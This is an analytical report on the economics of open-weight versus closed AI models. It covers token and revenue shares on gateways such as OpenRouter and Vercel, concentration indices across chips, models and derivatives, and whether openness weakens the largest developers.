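Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected daily token counts and prices for models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. They estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by the lowest price any host charged for it. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and almost 96% of the revenue. In the week of September 14, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million, while the highest-earning open models, DeepSeek's, brought in $76,000.

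Open models cost about 16% as much per token as closed ones, on average. At that price and with 21% of the tokens, they would earn 3.9% of the revenue under the formula above, close to the 4.2% that Nagle and Yue found. The price gap thus accounts for almost all of the low revenue share, but it doesn't explain why such cheap models had only a fifth of the tokens.

Competition among hosts keeps open models cheap. On OpenRouter, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Even when several companies sell the same closed model, they may not compete on price. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, cost the same from Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

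Benchmark scores did not explain the gap in use. The open models people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some scored higher and cost less than popular closed models. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on GPQA (75% to 67%) and on a coding test (52% to 46%) and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00, but GPT-4.1 had far more use. Among models with enough data, an open model had 63% to 88% less use than a closed one with similar prices and scores. Nagle and Yue present this as a correlation, since brand, reliability and other unmeasured qualities also affect use.

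To put a value on the difference, they simulated a switch. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and benchmark score, then moved all of the closed model's tokens to the open one. Depending on the benchmark and on which open model they chose, customers would have saved 57% to 80% of everything they spent on the platform, with a median of 70.6%. Applied to an estimated $35.1 billion market for model access in 2025, the median gives

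0.706 × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion

The market size is the weakest part of this calculation. OpenRouter handles at most about 1% of the market, and the $35.1 billion figure is based on an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Menlo estimated $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies, and Nagle and Yue assumed exponential growth for the rest of the year. If spending had stayed level, the year's total would have been $17.2 billion and the savings about $12 billion. Their two other methods, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, give median savings of $30 billion and $43 billion.

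The simulation also assumes that an open model would use as many tokens as the closed model it replaces, although an open model that writes longer answers would need more for the same task. Customers could get some of the savings without open models, by moving from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper one. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this when they run the calculation in reverse. In that calculation, spending would rise by only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year if open models disappeared and their users switched to the cheapest adequate closed ones.

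### Why customers paid more for closed models

Nagle and Yue suggest two kinds of explanation but cannot measure how much each contributes. The first is that customers may value things the data leave out. Benchmarks may miss differences in safety, style or reliability, and a company that has tuned its instructions to one model has to redo that work to switch. Large suppliers also offer someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. The second is that customers may be badly informed. They may not have noticed a better model, or may prefer a familiar brand because nobody will blame them for choosing it. Some organisations told the researchers they feared that foreign operatives could intercept queries to a Chinese model even if it ran on the organisation's own servers.

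*Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) compares companies' reluctance to adopt open models with their early reluctance to adopt open-source software. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, so the comparison suits the foundation's case. The comparison also depends on the assumption that much of the reluctance is a mistake that better information would correct.

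Lambert's *What comes next with open models*, published in Interconnects, supports the other explanation. It argues that many of the most impressive improvements in closed models do not show up on public benchmarks. Closed models did much better than open ones on Amazon's private software engineering test, which is consistent with this. If Lambert is right, many of the switches in the simulation would have given customers a worse model.

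Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) suggests that switching models may not be hard. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, and in July 2026 three in four of the larger customers changed at least a tenth of their model mix. However, these customers chose a service that makes switching easy, and the one-line change does not include the work of testing the result.

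The same data suggest that limited capability held open models back more than unfamiliarity did. On the gateway, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, both built for long agent tasks, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, but they produced all of the July increase in open models' share of spending. Customers paid for unfamiliar Chinese models once those models could do work that had gone to closed ones.

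### OpenRouter's figures since 2025

Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models processed about a third of all OpenRouter tokens by late 2025. Over the year to November, Chinese open models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens and other open models 13.7%. More than half of open-model use was roleplay and storytelling, which cost customers little per token. The researchers described roughly 30% as the current equilibrium share for open models.

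That equilibrium did not last. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the platform processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models among the top nine processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, in the week to November 22. Some Chinese models are closed, but if all six have open weights, they alone put the open share above half.

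A single model can change these shares substantially. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, the most used version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to December 7, down 28%. The drop, about 30 trillion tokens, was more than five times what the whole platform had processed in a week a year earlier. Free use adds to these swings, though it brings in no revenue. Dataconomy reports that giveaways, including one by the coding tool Cline, raised the token count of the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5.

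The average price of paid tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 per million in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to the reuse of stored input, which costs less than new input. Customers still spent 8.4 times as much in total, because they bought 52 times as many tokens.

Lambert and Brand used OpenRouter data to divide open-model tokens by country. The Chinese share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, while the American share fell sharply. These shares exclude closed models. If open models still accounted for a third of all tokens in January, Chinese open models accounted for about a quarter.

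OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten most used open models each month, which makes the change look more complete than it was. Meta's share falls from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, but zero means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. A company's share can also show as zero if use is spread across many of its models. But the top-ten limit doesn't explain the overall trend. In the annual report for 2026, which ranks developers rather than individual models, seven Chinese companies account for 83% of all open-weight tokens.

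All of this data comes from one marketplace, OpenRouter, whose users chose it for its access to many models. Nagle and Yue think such users are more willing to try alternatives than the average customer, so open models probably have a higher share on OpenRouter than elsewhere.

### Other gateways and surveys of companies

Open models' share of tokens rose even faster on Vercel's gateway, from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026). *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the share reached 36% in July and 56% in August. DeepSeek accounted for most of the growth up to July, rising from under 1% of tokens to a quarter. In coding, the gateway's largest use, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the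 spending.

Vercel counts only four open-weight developers: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Its figures therefore leave out Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's open models, and understate the open share. Vercel also values every request at the developer's list price, so its spending shares don't reflect any discounts that large customers negotiate.

The open share was much lower on the gateway that the data company Databricks runs for businesses. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 7.3% of the gateway's tokens in July 2026 and 30.9% in November. The figures cover more than 10,000 organisations, according to *IA en entreprise* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026). In July the open share was five times as high on Vercel's gateway as on Databricks', so neither gateway can represent companies in general, but the share rose on both.

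Menlo Ventures has the largest recent survey of spending. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 400 decision-makers at American enterprises for Menlo in September 2026, and their combined AI budgets exceeded $4 billion. As an investor in Anthropic, Menlo benefits when closed models look strong. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that open models' share rose from 11% to 19% in a year but does not say of what. The growth figures in the same report fit a share of tokens. Open-model use grew 22.5-fold and closed-model use 12.1-fold, which would turn 11% into

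(0.11 × 22.5) ÷ (0.11 × 22.5 + 0.89 × 12.1) = 18.7%

Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed models $0.70. At those prices, open models' 19% of tokens accounts for about 4% of spending, the same share Nagle and Yue found on OpenRouter a year earlier.

| Source | Period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
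| Aubakirova and colleagues, OpenRouter | Late 2025 | About 33% | Not given |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Kitson, on Vercel's data | August 2026 | 56% | Not given |
| 观察者网, on Menlo's survey | September 2026 | 19% | About 4% (calculated) |
| Blake, on Databricks' data | November 2026 | 30.9% | Not given |

Menlo also found that Chinese models account for 89% of what American enterprises spend on open models, with Moonshot AI's Kimi alone at 61%. Much of this spending, which 观察者网's headline describes as money paid to Chinese AI, may go to American hosts. The coding company Cursor, for example, built on a Chinese open model and runs it with help from Fireworks, an American hosting company.

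EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026) reports that 58% of the 259 executives who answered a Capgemini survey question about their mix of models expected to use more open-weight ones. These are forecasts, and the 58% could include executives who expect their companies to go from almost no use to only a little. Every survey on the subject, including Menlo's, is also limited because many respondents may not know what they use now. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a September survey about organisations with at least 100 employees, 27% of those who answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

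Carey writes in *Mozilla Report* that Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026 and that enterprises still struggle to get open models into production. Mozilla's own announcement mentions "950+ developers", perhaps because not everyone answered every question.

The announcement's best-known claim, that open models have about a third of use but 4% of revenue, does not seem to come from the survey. The two numbers match OpenRouter studies of different periods. The one-third figure is from late 2025, while the 4% figure is from months when open models had 21% of tokens. At the mid-2025 price gap between open and closed models, a third of the tokens would have brought in about 7% of the revenue.

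### Use that the counts miss

The gateways see only the requests that pass through them. What they miss can make the open share look too low or too high:

| Missing use | Effect on the measured open share |
|---|---|
| Open models on companies' own servers and personal computers | Too low |
| Open models inside other companies' products | Too low |
| Closed models bought directly from their developers | Too high |
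| Subscriptions to chat services such as ChatGPT | Too high |
| Models inside large cloud services | Probably too high |
| Models running on phones | Unclear |

A hospital that runs an open model on its own hardware sends no tokens through a gateway and pays no per-token fees. Its use would be missing from the spending figures even if a survey asked about every AI bill, because its costs are recorded as servers and electricity. Download growth doesn't measure this use either, since one download can serve any number of people.

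People can use a product without knowing which model it runs on. According to Interconnects, Cursor fine-tuned its coding model, Composer, from a large Chinese open model. A programmer who uses Composer might tell a survey that they use Cursor, without knowing that an open model is involved. Nagle and Yue exclude fine-tuned models from their analysis.

Direct sales are probably the largest omission on the closed side. Nagle and Yue point out that companies with strict security requirements tend to sign contracts with closed developers instead of using a marketplace. Cloud services such as Amazon's and Microsoft's offer both open and closed models, so leaving them out raises the measured open share only if their customers favour closed models more than gateway users do. That is likely, because much of the leading closed developers' business runs through these clouds.

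AI use on phones could raise or lower the share that runs on open models. Some apps run small open-weight models on the device, but phone makers also build in their own small models and do not publish the weights.

Menlo's survey should capture more of the direct contracts than a gateway can, and its 19% is well below the shares on OpenRouter and Vercel. This suggests that the gateways overstate how much of companies' paid AI use runs on open models. The share of all AI use remains uncertain because the survey's price and spending figures leave out most use on private hardware. The leading American developers probably use less than half of the world's AI chips, so a lot of open-model use could be going uncounted on the rest.

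## Can concentration and participation be measured on one scale?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) can measure concentration in chips, models and derivatives on one scale because it is calculated only from each participant's share. On recent figures, chip ownership scores about 0.12, releases of notable models about 0.10, and new derivatives, grouped by base model, between about 0.2 and 0.5. Making derivatives therefore scores as the most concentrated activity, even though almost anyone can do it. This ranking is a poor guide to who has the most power because the shares describe such different things.

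### Stocks, counts and flows

Epoch AI's chip figure is a stock, the computing power that owners had accumulated by a given date. If sales stopped, it would stay near 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) until owners retired old hardware. The AI Index's count of notable models restarts at zero every January. Downloads are a flow, and one program can generate thousands of them. Derivatives are files that stay on Hugging Face whether or not anybody opens them.

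These units can't be converted into one another. Downloads of the main open language models grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, while the stock of AI chips has roughly tripled each year. These rates don't show how much faster openness is growing than concentration, because automated tests can multiply downloads at almost no cost. To triple the stock of chips in a year, manufacturers have to produce twice as much computing power as already exists, and buyers have to pay for it.

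Headlines can also obscure whether a growth rate refers to a stock or a flow. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* describes total capacity, while Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* describes the capacity sold each quarter. The rates differ because only the older estimate includes the 2023 rush for chips, but a reader of both titles might conclude that the stock is growing faster than the sales that add to it.

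### A growing count and a shrinking share

A participant can grow quickly and still lose ground. Between March 2025 and March 2026, cumulative downloads of American models rose from 177 million to 723 million in Lambert and Brand's data, or 4.1-fold. Downloads of all the models they assign to a region grew 6.0-fold. The American share therefore changed from 52% to

52% × (4.1 ÷ 6.0) = 35%

It would be correct to report either that American downloads had quadrupled or that the American share had fallen by a third.

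The same thing happened with chips. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%. But the world total grew from about 2.5 million to 20 million H100e over that period, so everyone else's computing power grew sixfold, from about 0.9 million to 5.8 million H100e.

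Whether the count or the share matters more depends on what people want to do. A university that wants to train a model of a fixed size benefits when more computing power exists outside the hyperscalers. A start-up that wants to match the leading developers needs more computing power as theirs grows, so its share matters more.

The HHI uses only shares, so it would stay the same if every participant became ten times larger. It can measure how evenly companies divide an activity, but not the total amount of that activity.

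### The same calculation at three stages

**Chips.** Google owns about 25% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and the other four hyperscalers share the remaining 46 points of the 71%. The sum of squares is lowest if those four have equal shares:

0.25² + 4 × 0.115² = 0.115

Meta's 2.3 million H100e is 11.5% of the total. If the other three had, say, 17%, 12% and 5.5%, the result would rise only to 0.122. Assuming no unidentified owner is larger than CoreWeave, the owners outside the five add at most about 0.012, even if we count all Chinese companies as one owner. A range of 0.115 to 0.135 is therefore reasonable.

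**Models.** Stanford HAI lists 20 organisations for 2025, with 90 model credits between them. OpenAI has 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, while five organisations have one each. The squares of all 20 counts add up to 806, so the index is

806 ÷ 90² = 0.0995

The calculation excludes organisations that the chart does not list. In the April version of the data, the three leaders have 20, 14 and 11 models. If the other organisations' counts stayed the same, the index would be 0.104.

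**Derivatives.** In February 2026, Qwen was the base for 69% of new language-model derivatives and Llama for 11%. These two shares alone give

0.69² + 0.11² = 0.49

If nobody else had more than Llama's 11%, the index could not exceed 0.51. With the shares that Lambert and Brand describe as typical, about 40% for Qwen and 10% each for Meta and Google, the index is between 0.18 and 0.22.

Hugging Face's August 2026 counts are newer, but they cover all existing derivatives instead of one month's additions. Qwen had 151,448, Google 82,506 and Meta about 58,000. The repackager Unsloth was between Google and Meta. The index calculated from these four alone is at most 0.30, and including smaller developers would lower it.

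| What the companies divide | Period | HHI | Equal participants with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, by owner | End of 2025 | 0.115–0.135 | 7–9 |
| Notable models, by builder | 2025 | 0.10 | 10 |
| New language-model derivatives, by base model | February 2026 | 0.49–0.51 | 2 |
| The same, with typical shares | May 2025 to March 2026 | 0.18–0.22 | About 5 |
| All derivatives on Hugging Face, by listed parent | August 2026 | At most 0.30 | At least 3 |

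The gap between chips and models is too small to be meaningful, given the assumptions behind both scores. Derivatives score higher even with the typical shares, so their lead does not depend on one exceptional month.

### Why the most open stage scores highest

The calculation for derivatives groups them by who built the base model, not by who adapted it. Suppose 10,000 people each publish one derivative, 6,900 of them from Qwen and 1,100 from Llama. The HHI is at least 0.49 when the derivatives are grouped by base model, but 0.0001 when they are grouped by the person who published them. Participation is extremely wide in this example, but most participants rely on one supplier.

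Being able to copy model files helps one supplier reach a share that would be very hard to reach in chips. Every downstream developer in the world can use the same Qwen file at once, so Alibaba needs no extra capacity to supply 10,000 more developers. A chip that Google is using is unavailable to anyone else, and Google cannot own more chips than factories can make.

The index also leaves out the cost of entry. A newcomer that wanted 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have needed a million H100e. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $43,000 for a B300, which counts as about 2.5 H100e, the chips alone would have cost around $17 billion. The computing for an eight-billion-parameter base model costs about $1 million. Many more organisations can afford that, though spending it does not make a model popular. The economist Piyush Akimitsu accepts in *Artificial Intelligence*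 (2026) that a firm with a high share may not be able to raise prices where entry is easy.

Another problem is that units of the same kind can differ greatly in value. GPT-6 Astra and Llama 2-70B each count as one notable model, although Astra used about 1,100 times as much training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* makes a similar point about downloads, since one may lead to billions of requests and another to none.

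Weighting downloads by computation can reverse a ranking. By May 2026, Qwen3-0.6B had 108 million downloads and DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million. For each token, the Qwen model uses 0.6 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion. If every download led to the same number of tokens, the ratio of DeepSeek's computation to Qwen's would be

(24.8 × 37) ÷ (108 × 0.6) = 14

Nobody knows how many tokens a typical download leads to, and the number surely differs between the two models. The example shows only that the model with fewer downloads could easily account for more computing.

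Finally, separate scores for each stage don't show whether the same companies are strong at several stages. If four companies owned the chips, four others built the models and another four supplied the base models for derivatives, all with equal shares, each stage would have an HHI of 0.25. If the same four companies did all three jobs, every score would still be 0.25, but a customer would have four companies to deal with instead of twelve. Google similarly has a share of all three stages, with 25% of the computing power, 13% of the model credits and typically about 10% of new derivatives.

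### How the boundary of the market changes the score

The choice of participants can matter more than the data. Suppose the whole market consists of the five leading American developers. With Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power they used at the end of 2025, in millions of H100e, the index is

(1.74² + 1.58² + 1.19² + 1.00² + 0.62²) ÷ 6.13² = 0.22

Five companies with equal shares would score 0.20, so most of this result comes from including five companies. The same five add only 0.033 to the index when their shares are measured against the 16 million H100e that Epoch AI thinks were in operation, and 0.021 when measured against all 20 million sold.

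Download concentration is just as sensitive to which models and developers are counted. In Longpre and colleagues' data on models of every type, the HHI for publishers was about 0.05 in the year to August 2025. Lambert and Brand, who follow language models, found that Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, compared with 71.2 million for the next eight major developers combined. The HHI among those nine is at least 0.47, roughly nine times as high. Part of the difference comes from the date, but much of it comes from the narrower choice of models and developers.

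Leaving out less downloaded models also changes the Gini coefficient. Friedman's snapshot of the 3,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in July 2026 has a coefficient of about 0.78, compared with at least 0.977 for the whole site in August. The August figure includes the less downloaded models, so the difference doesn't show that downloads became more concentrated between the two months.

### Attempts to measure the whole supply chain

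*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies how one company's choices affect the next company in the chain. It finds that explanations can lose accuracy as companies pass them along, and that a base model provider's design choices affect the products others build by fine-tuning its model. These case studies are a reason to measure dependence between companies, but they do not produce a concentration score.

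Akimitsu comes closest to the calculation above, with HHI scores for layers from minerals to models. Converted to the scale from 0 to 1, they include:

| Layer | HHI | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models on OpenRouter | 0.115 | Companies |
| Cloud infrastructure | 0.141 | Companies |
| High-bandwidth memory | 0.417 | Companies |
| Advanced chip packaging | 0.81 | Companies |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 1.00 | Companies |
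| Gallium production | 0.98 | Countries |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest near the user and severe near the raw materials, where it is beyond the reach of competition authorities. The method has useful safeguards. It squares only the shares of named participants, so each score is a minimum, and it grades every figure by the quality of the evidence.

Switching from companies to countries exaggerates part of the gradient. If we also compare model builders by country, the score for 2025 is roughly 0.4, about the same as for memory. Akimitsu's higher figure of 0.55 for 2026 comes from only 23 models released by July. The switch does not affect the scores for packaging and lithography, because a single company dominates each. The finding that chip manufacturing is much more concentrated than chip ownership therefore holds.

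Akimitsu's figures also show how much the results depend on which models are counted. Using 164 models from Epoch AI's data for 2025, Akimitsu gets an index of 0.049 for developers, about half the 0.10 from the AI Index's list. China leads the United States by 79 models to 68 in Akimitsu's list, while the United States leads by 50 to 30 in the AI Index's. Akimitsu's list is longer and probably includes more models from smaller developers, which would lower the index. Neither list covers derivatives. New derivatives have an index of 0.49, which would place them above memory in Akimitsu's table.

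In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from relationships between organisations instead of products. They searched for news about 36 model providers and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or works with whom. The filtered network has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. A manual check of 50 extracted relationships confirmed 45 in full and found one error, while the sources for the other four were no longer available.

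For established links between companies, the HHI is 0.054 for computing and hardware, 0.036 for models and 0.012 for investment. These scores look low because they are based on counts of links rather than market share. Each link counts once a month whatever its size, so Amazon's 2023 agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic counts the same as a small funding round. Cen and colleagues say that weighting companies by revenue would probably raise the scores.

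The model score is equivalent to about 28 equal companies. Cen and colleagues searched for 36 providers, and they take the lower score as a sign of good coverage. That inference is weak because a search for 36 companies by name will return many links to those companies, whatever the rest of the market looks like.

Their conclusion that concentration is rising also depends on the measure. They report that the Gini coefficient and the share of links held by the top 10% of companies have risen since 2022, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which means a lower HHI and therefore less concentration. The most likely explanation is that many companies with one or two links have joined the network, which lengthens the tail without making the leaders more dominant.

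The network is still useful for a joint measure because it records ties that stage-by-stage scores miss. For example, a researcher could use it to identify which chip owners have invested in which builders, then recalculate the scores with those companies grouped together.

### What a joint measure would need

A joint measure would have to cover the same year and the same organisations at every stage. The chip figures above are for the end of 2025, the model figures are for all of 2025, and the highest derivative figure is for one month of 2026. The sources also group organisations differently. Cen and colleagues count DeepMind as part of Google, while Epoch AI's estimates of chip use separate the two. Hugging Face counts Unsloth as a separate source of derivatives, even when Unsloth started from a Qwen model.

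A single scale would also need rules for ownership, control and revenue. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies informally and notes that outside investors or data-centre developers own part of some sites, including some of xAI's. It also reports that since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, which weakens the case for counting the chips behind that service as OpenAI's. The clearest solution would be to publish one set of scores for separate companies and another for groups of linked companies.

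The index would need to weight models by training compute, but Our World in Data notes that this figure is missing for about half of the notable models. Analysts could include these models by calculating the index twice, with low and high guesses for their compute, and publishing both results. Weighting the chip stage would also be difficult, since Epoch AI considers H100e conversions most accurate for training and less accurate for other work.

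Derivatives would need to be weighted by how much they are used. Ideally, the weight would be the number of tokens each derivative processes, traced back to the original base model. Private servers do not report token counts, so a practical substitute would be downloads, counting each user once. Friedman suggests combining downloads with model size, numerical precision, active deployments and hardware use.

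Each score would also need an uncertainty range. Epoch AI estimates companies' chip holdings by running a model many times with different assumptions. Two companies' ranges can overlap because nobody knows exactly how many chips Nvidia sold, even if one company clearly bought more than the other. Analysts should therefore calculate every company's share and the HHI within each run, then report the range of results. Among the five chip users, moving DeepMind alone from its median to the top of its range raises the HHI from 0.22 to 0.24.

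Even with all this information, combining the stages into one number would be a mistake, because somebody would have to decide how many derivatives are worth as much as a data centre, and no evidence supports any particular answer. A small table would be more useful. It would list the HHI, the number of active participants, and the amount of computing or use at each stage.

### A checklist for the next headline

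- What is one unit, and can a single user or program add many of them?
- Is the figure a total at one date or the amount added over a period?
- If a count has grown, did the participant's share grow too? If a share has fallen, did the amount still rise?
- Which companies, countries or models make up the 100%?
- Who gets the credit: the owner or the user of a chip, the publisher of a file or the builder of its base model?
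- Is the latest period complete? The AI Index's chip total for the end of 2025 was missing weeks of sales.
- Has the publisher revised the figure? An Epoch AI newsletter put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%, before the estimates became 71% and 63%. The level changed by several points, but the rise hardly changed.
- Does a second source have its own data, or is it repeating the first?

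## Does wide adaptation weaken the position of the largest builders?

Open-weight models put some pressure on closed developers' prices, and builders cannot take back weights they have released. There is much less evidence that open-weight models have weakened the largest companies' control of new frontier models or chips. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) similarly finds that the market for base models has been lively for three years, but that structural risks remain at other stages of the supply chain and incumbents may become entrenched in the long run.

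### How an open model limits prices

A customer will pay extra for a closed model only if it is worth the difference. The most its developer can charge for a task is therefore roughly

price of the open model + extra value of the closed model

If an open model costs $0.50 per million tokens, a customer who gets no extra value from a closed model will pay at most $0.50 per million tokens for it. A programmer who gets $5 more value per million tokens from the closed model will pay up to $5.50.

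In *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), the economist Alex Smolin examines how open models affect the pricing of closed ones. Users who get little value from AI switch to the cheap open model, while those who get a lot stay with the closed one. The closed developer's best response is to cut prices for the users in between, who might otherwise leave or split their use between the two.

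The evidence for this division of users is better than the evidence for the price cuts. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines use on OpenRouter and on Microsoft's cloud. Programmers mostly chose models close to the frontier, while much weaker models dominated roleplay and translation. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet never reached 30% of tokens during the study. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis still put the price gap at about 90% when they published the work in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. If customers had seen open and closed models as interchangeable, closed developers would have had to give up most of that premium.

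The price of the performance that led the field in 2023 did fall, by a factor of about 1,000, but open models were not the only cause. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading developers. In the working-paper version, Korinek and Vipra (2024) note that OpenAI cut the cost of generating text by 92% in under 20 months and often updated its models just after a competitor had overtaken them. They compare this to Bertrand competition, in which companies with near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of producing one more unit.

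Cheaper tokens don't necessarily mean less income for builders. In 2025 the average price customers paid on OpenRouter hardly changed, because they moved to better models as the old ones got cheaper. In 2026 the average price fell sharply, but customers bought so many more tokens that their total spending rose.

### Changing the host or the model

Openness weakens hosting companies more clearly than it weakens builders. A customer who dislikes one host of an open model can get the same model from another, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for OpenRouter's customers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 competing to serve some of the same open models.

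Changing models is harder. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single model. They seem to have tried alternatives without relying on them. Lisk (2026), who also studied OpenRouter, cautions that low prices and easy switching do not make models interchangeable.

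Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025, and the ten most used models at the end of the year were all less than ten months old. But all three companies train closed models with very large amounts of computing power, so the lead can pass from one large builder to another without improving smaller builders' chances.

### Influence, research and skills

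Kaffee and Longpre argue that policymakers who watch only frontier training runs and computing budgets overlook a second source of power, the models that developers build on. These models affect which languages work well and which cultural assumptions end up in everyday software. They add that a single repackaged release can influence adoption as much as a major base model. Kaffee leads Hugging Face's work on EU policy, so her employer gains if governments pay more attention to open models.

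Counts of derivatives support the claim that leadership can change within one generation of models. Qwen replaced Llama as the most common base in less than a year. However, Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is itself one of the most prolific builders of notable models, so influence mostly passed from one large company to another. Repackagers can decide which version of Qwen is easiest to run, but they can't train its successor.

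Outside researchers benefit more directly, because anyone with the weights can examine a model's internal calculations, alter them and publish the results without asking the builder. This benefit is shrinking in one respect, because builders are disclosing less about their data. Kaffee and Longpre report that in 2025, for the first time, people downloaded opaque open-weight models more often than models that met basic open-source criteria.

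Adaptation also teaches many people to fine-tune and run models, but training a frontier model takes different experience, which people can get only where there are enough chips. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, and note that companies use access to computing power to recruit. The people best able to build a competing base model have therefore gathered in a few companies.

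### What openness leaves in the same hands

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) make the best-known case against the idea that openness spreads power. They accept that open models allow some outside scrutiny and let people reuse and extend existing work, but conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power, and that vague claims about openness can draw attention away from that concentration. They write in an earlier version, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), that AI depends on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies".

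Meta's latest open-weight model, for example, is available from Hugging Face or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Customers who run the model on one of those cloud services pay a hyperscaler, even though the weights came from Meta.

Large technology companies have also invested in the organisations that make open models available. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra listed Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia among Hugging Face's investors, Microsoft and Nvidia among Mistral's, and Alibaba and Tencent among Moonshot AI's. Investment alone does not give these companies control, and Hugging Face distributes many models that compete with its investors' own. Still, few important organisations in open AI are financially independent of the largest companies.

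Widder and colleagues' argument is stronger for building models than for using them. A company can move Qwen from Amazon's cloud to Google's, or to its own server, but it can't do that with a closed model unless the developer offers it there. Open weights thus let customers choose a model and a chip owner separately, which makes it harder for one company to use its strength in chips to sell its models, or the reverse.

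A release can also weaken one large builder and benefit another. Meta was behind the frontier and earned its money from advertising when it published the first Llama in 2023. Korinek and Vipra argue that giving the model away was the only way for Meta to be relevant in the market, and that it cost the company little. OpenAI sold access to its models, so it had more to lose from a free alternative.

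### Economies of scale

Korinek and Vipra expect the economics of training to favour a few builders in the long run. A builder pays for the initial training once, pays a smaller fixed cost to tune the model for each kind of use, and then answers requests cheaply. The more customers it has, the less each must contribute to the fixed costs. A simple formula shows how this limits the number of builders:

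n = m × R ÷ F

The market can support mR/F builders, where R is the market's annual revenue, m is the share of revenue left after the cost of running the models, and F is what each builder must spend a year to keep up. If annual revenue is $60 billion, half is left after running costs, and each builder must spend $5 billion, the market can support six builders. If revenue then doubles while the required spending triples, the market can support only four.

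Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier training has grown about threefold a year. If revenue grows more slowly, the market moves towards a natural monopoly, in which a single company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They add that revenue may grow just as fast, and in 2025 it did. Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses' spending on model access rose 2.4-fold in six months, from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion, whereas costs that triple in a year rise only about 1.7-fold in six months.

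The number of builders has not shrunk so far. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. xAI's success shows that a newcomer can catch up, but only with a great deal of money. The number of organisations with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 in 2025, mostly because of newcomers with open models, although some of these newcomers had only modified other builders' models.

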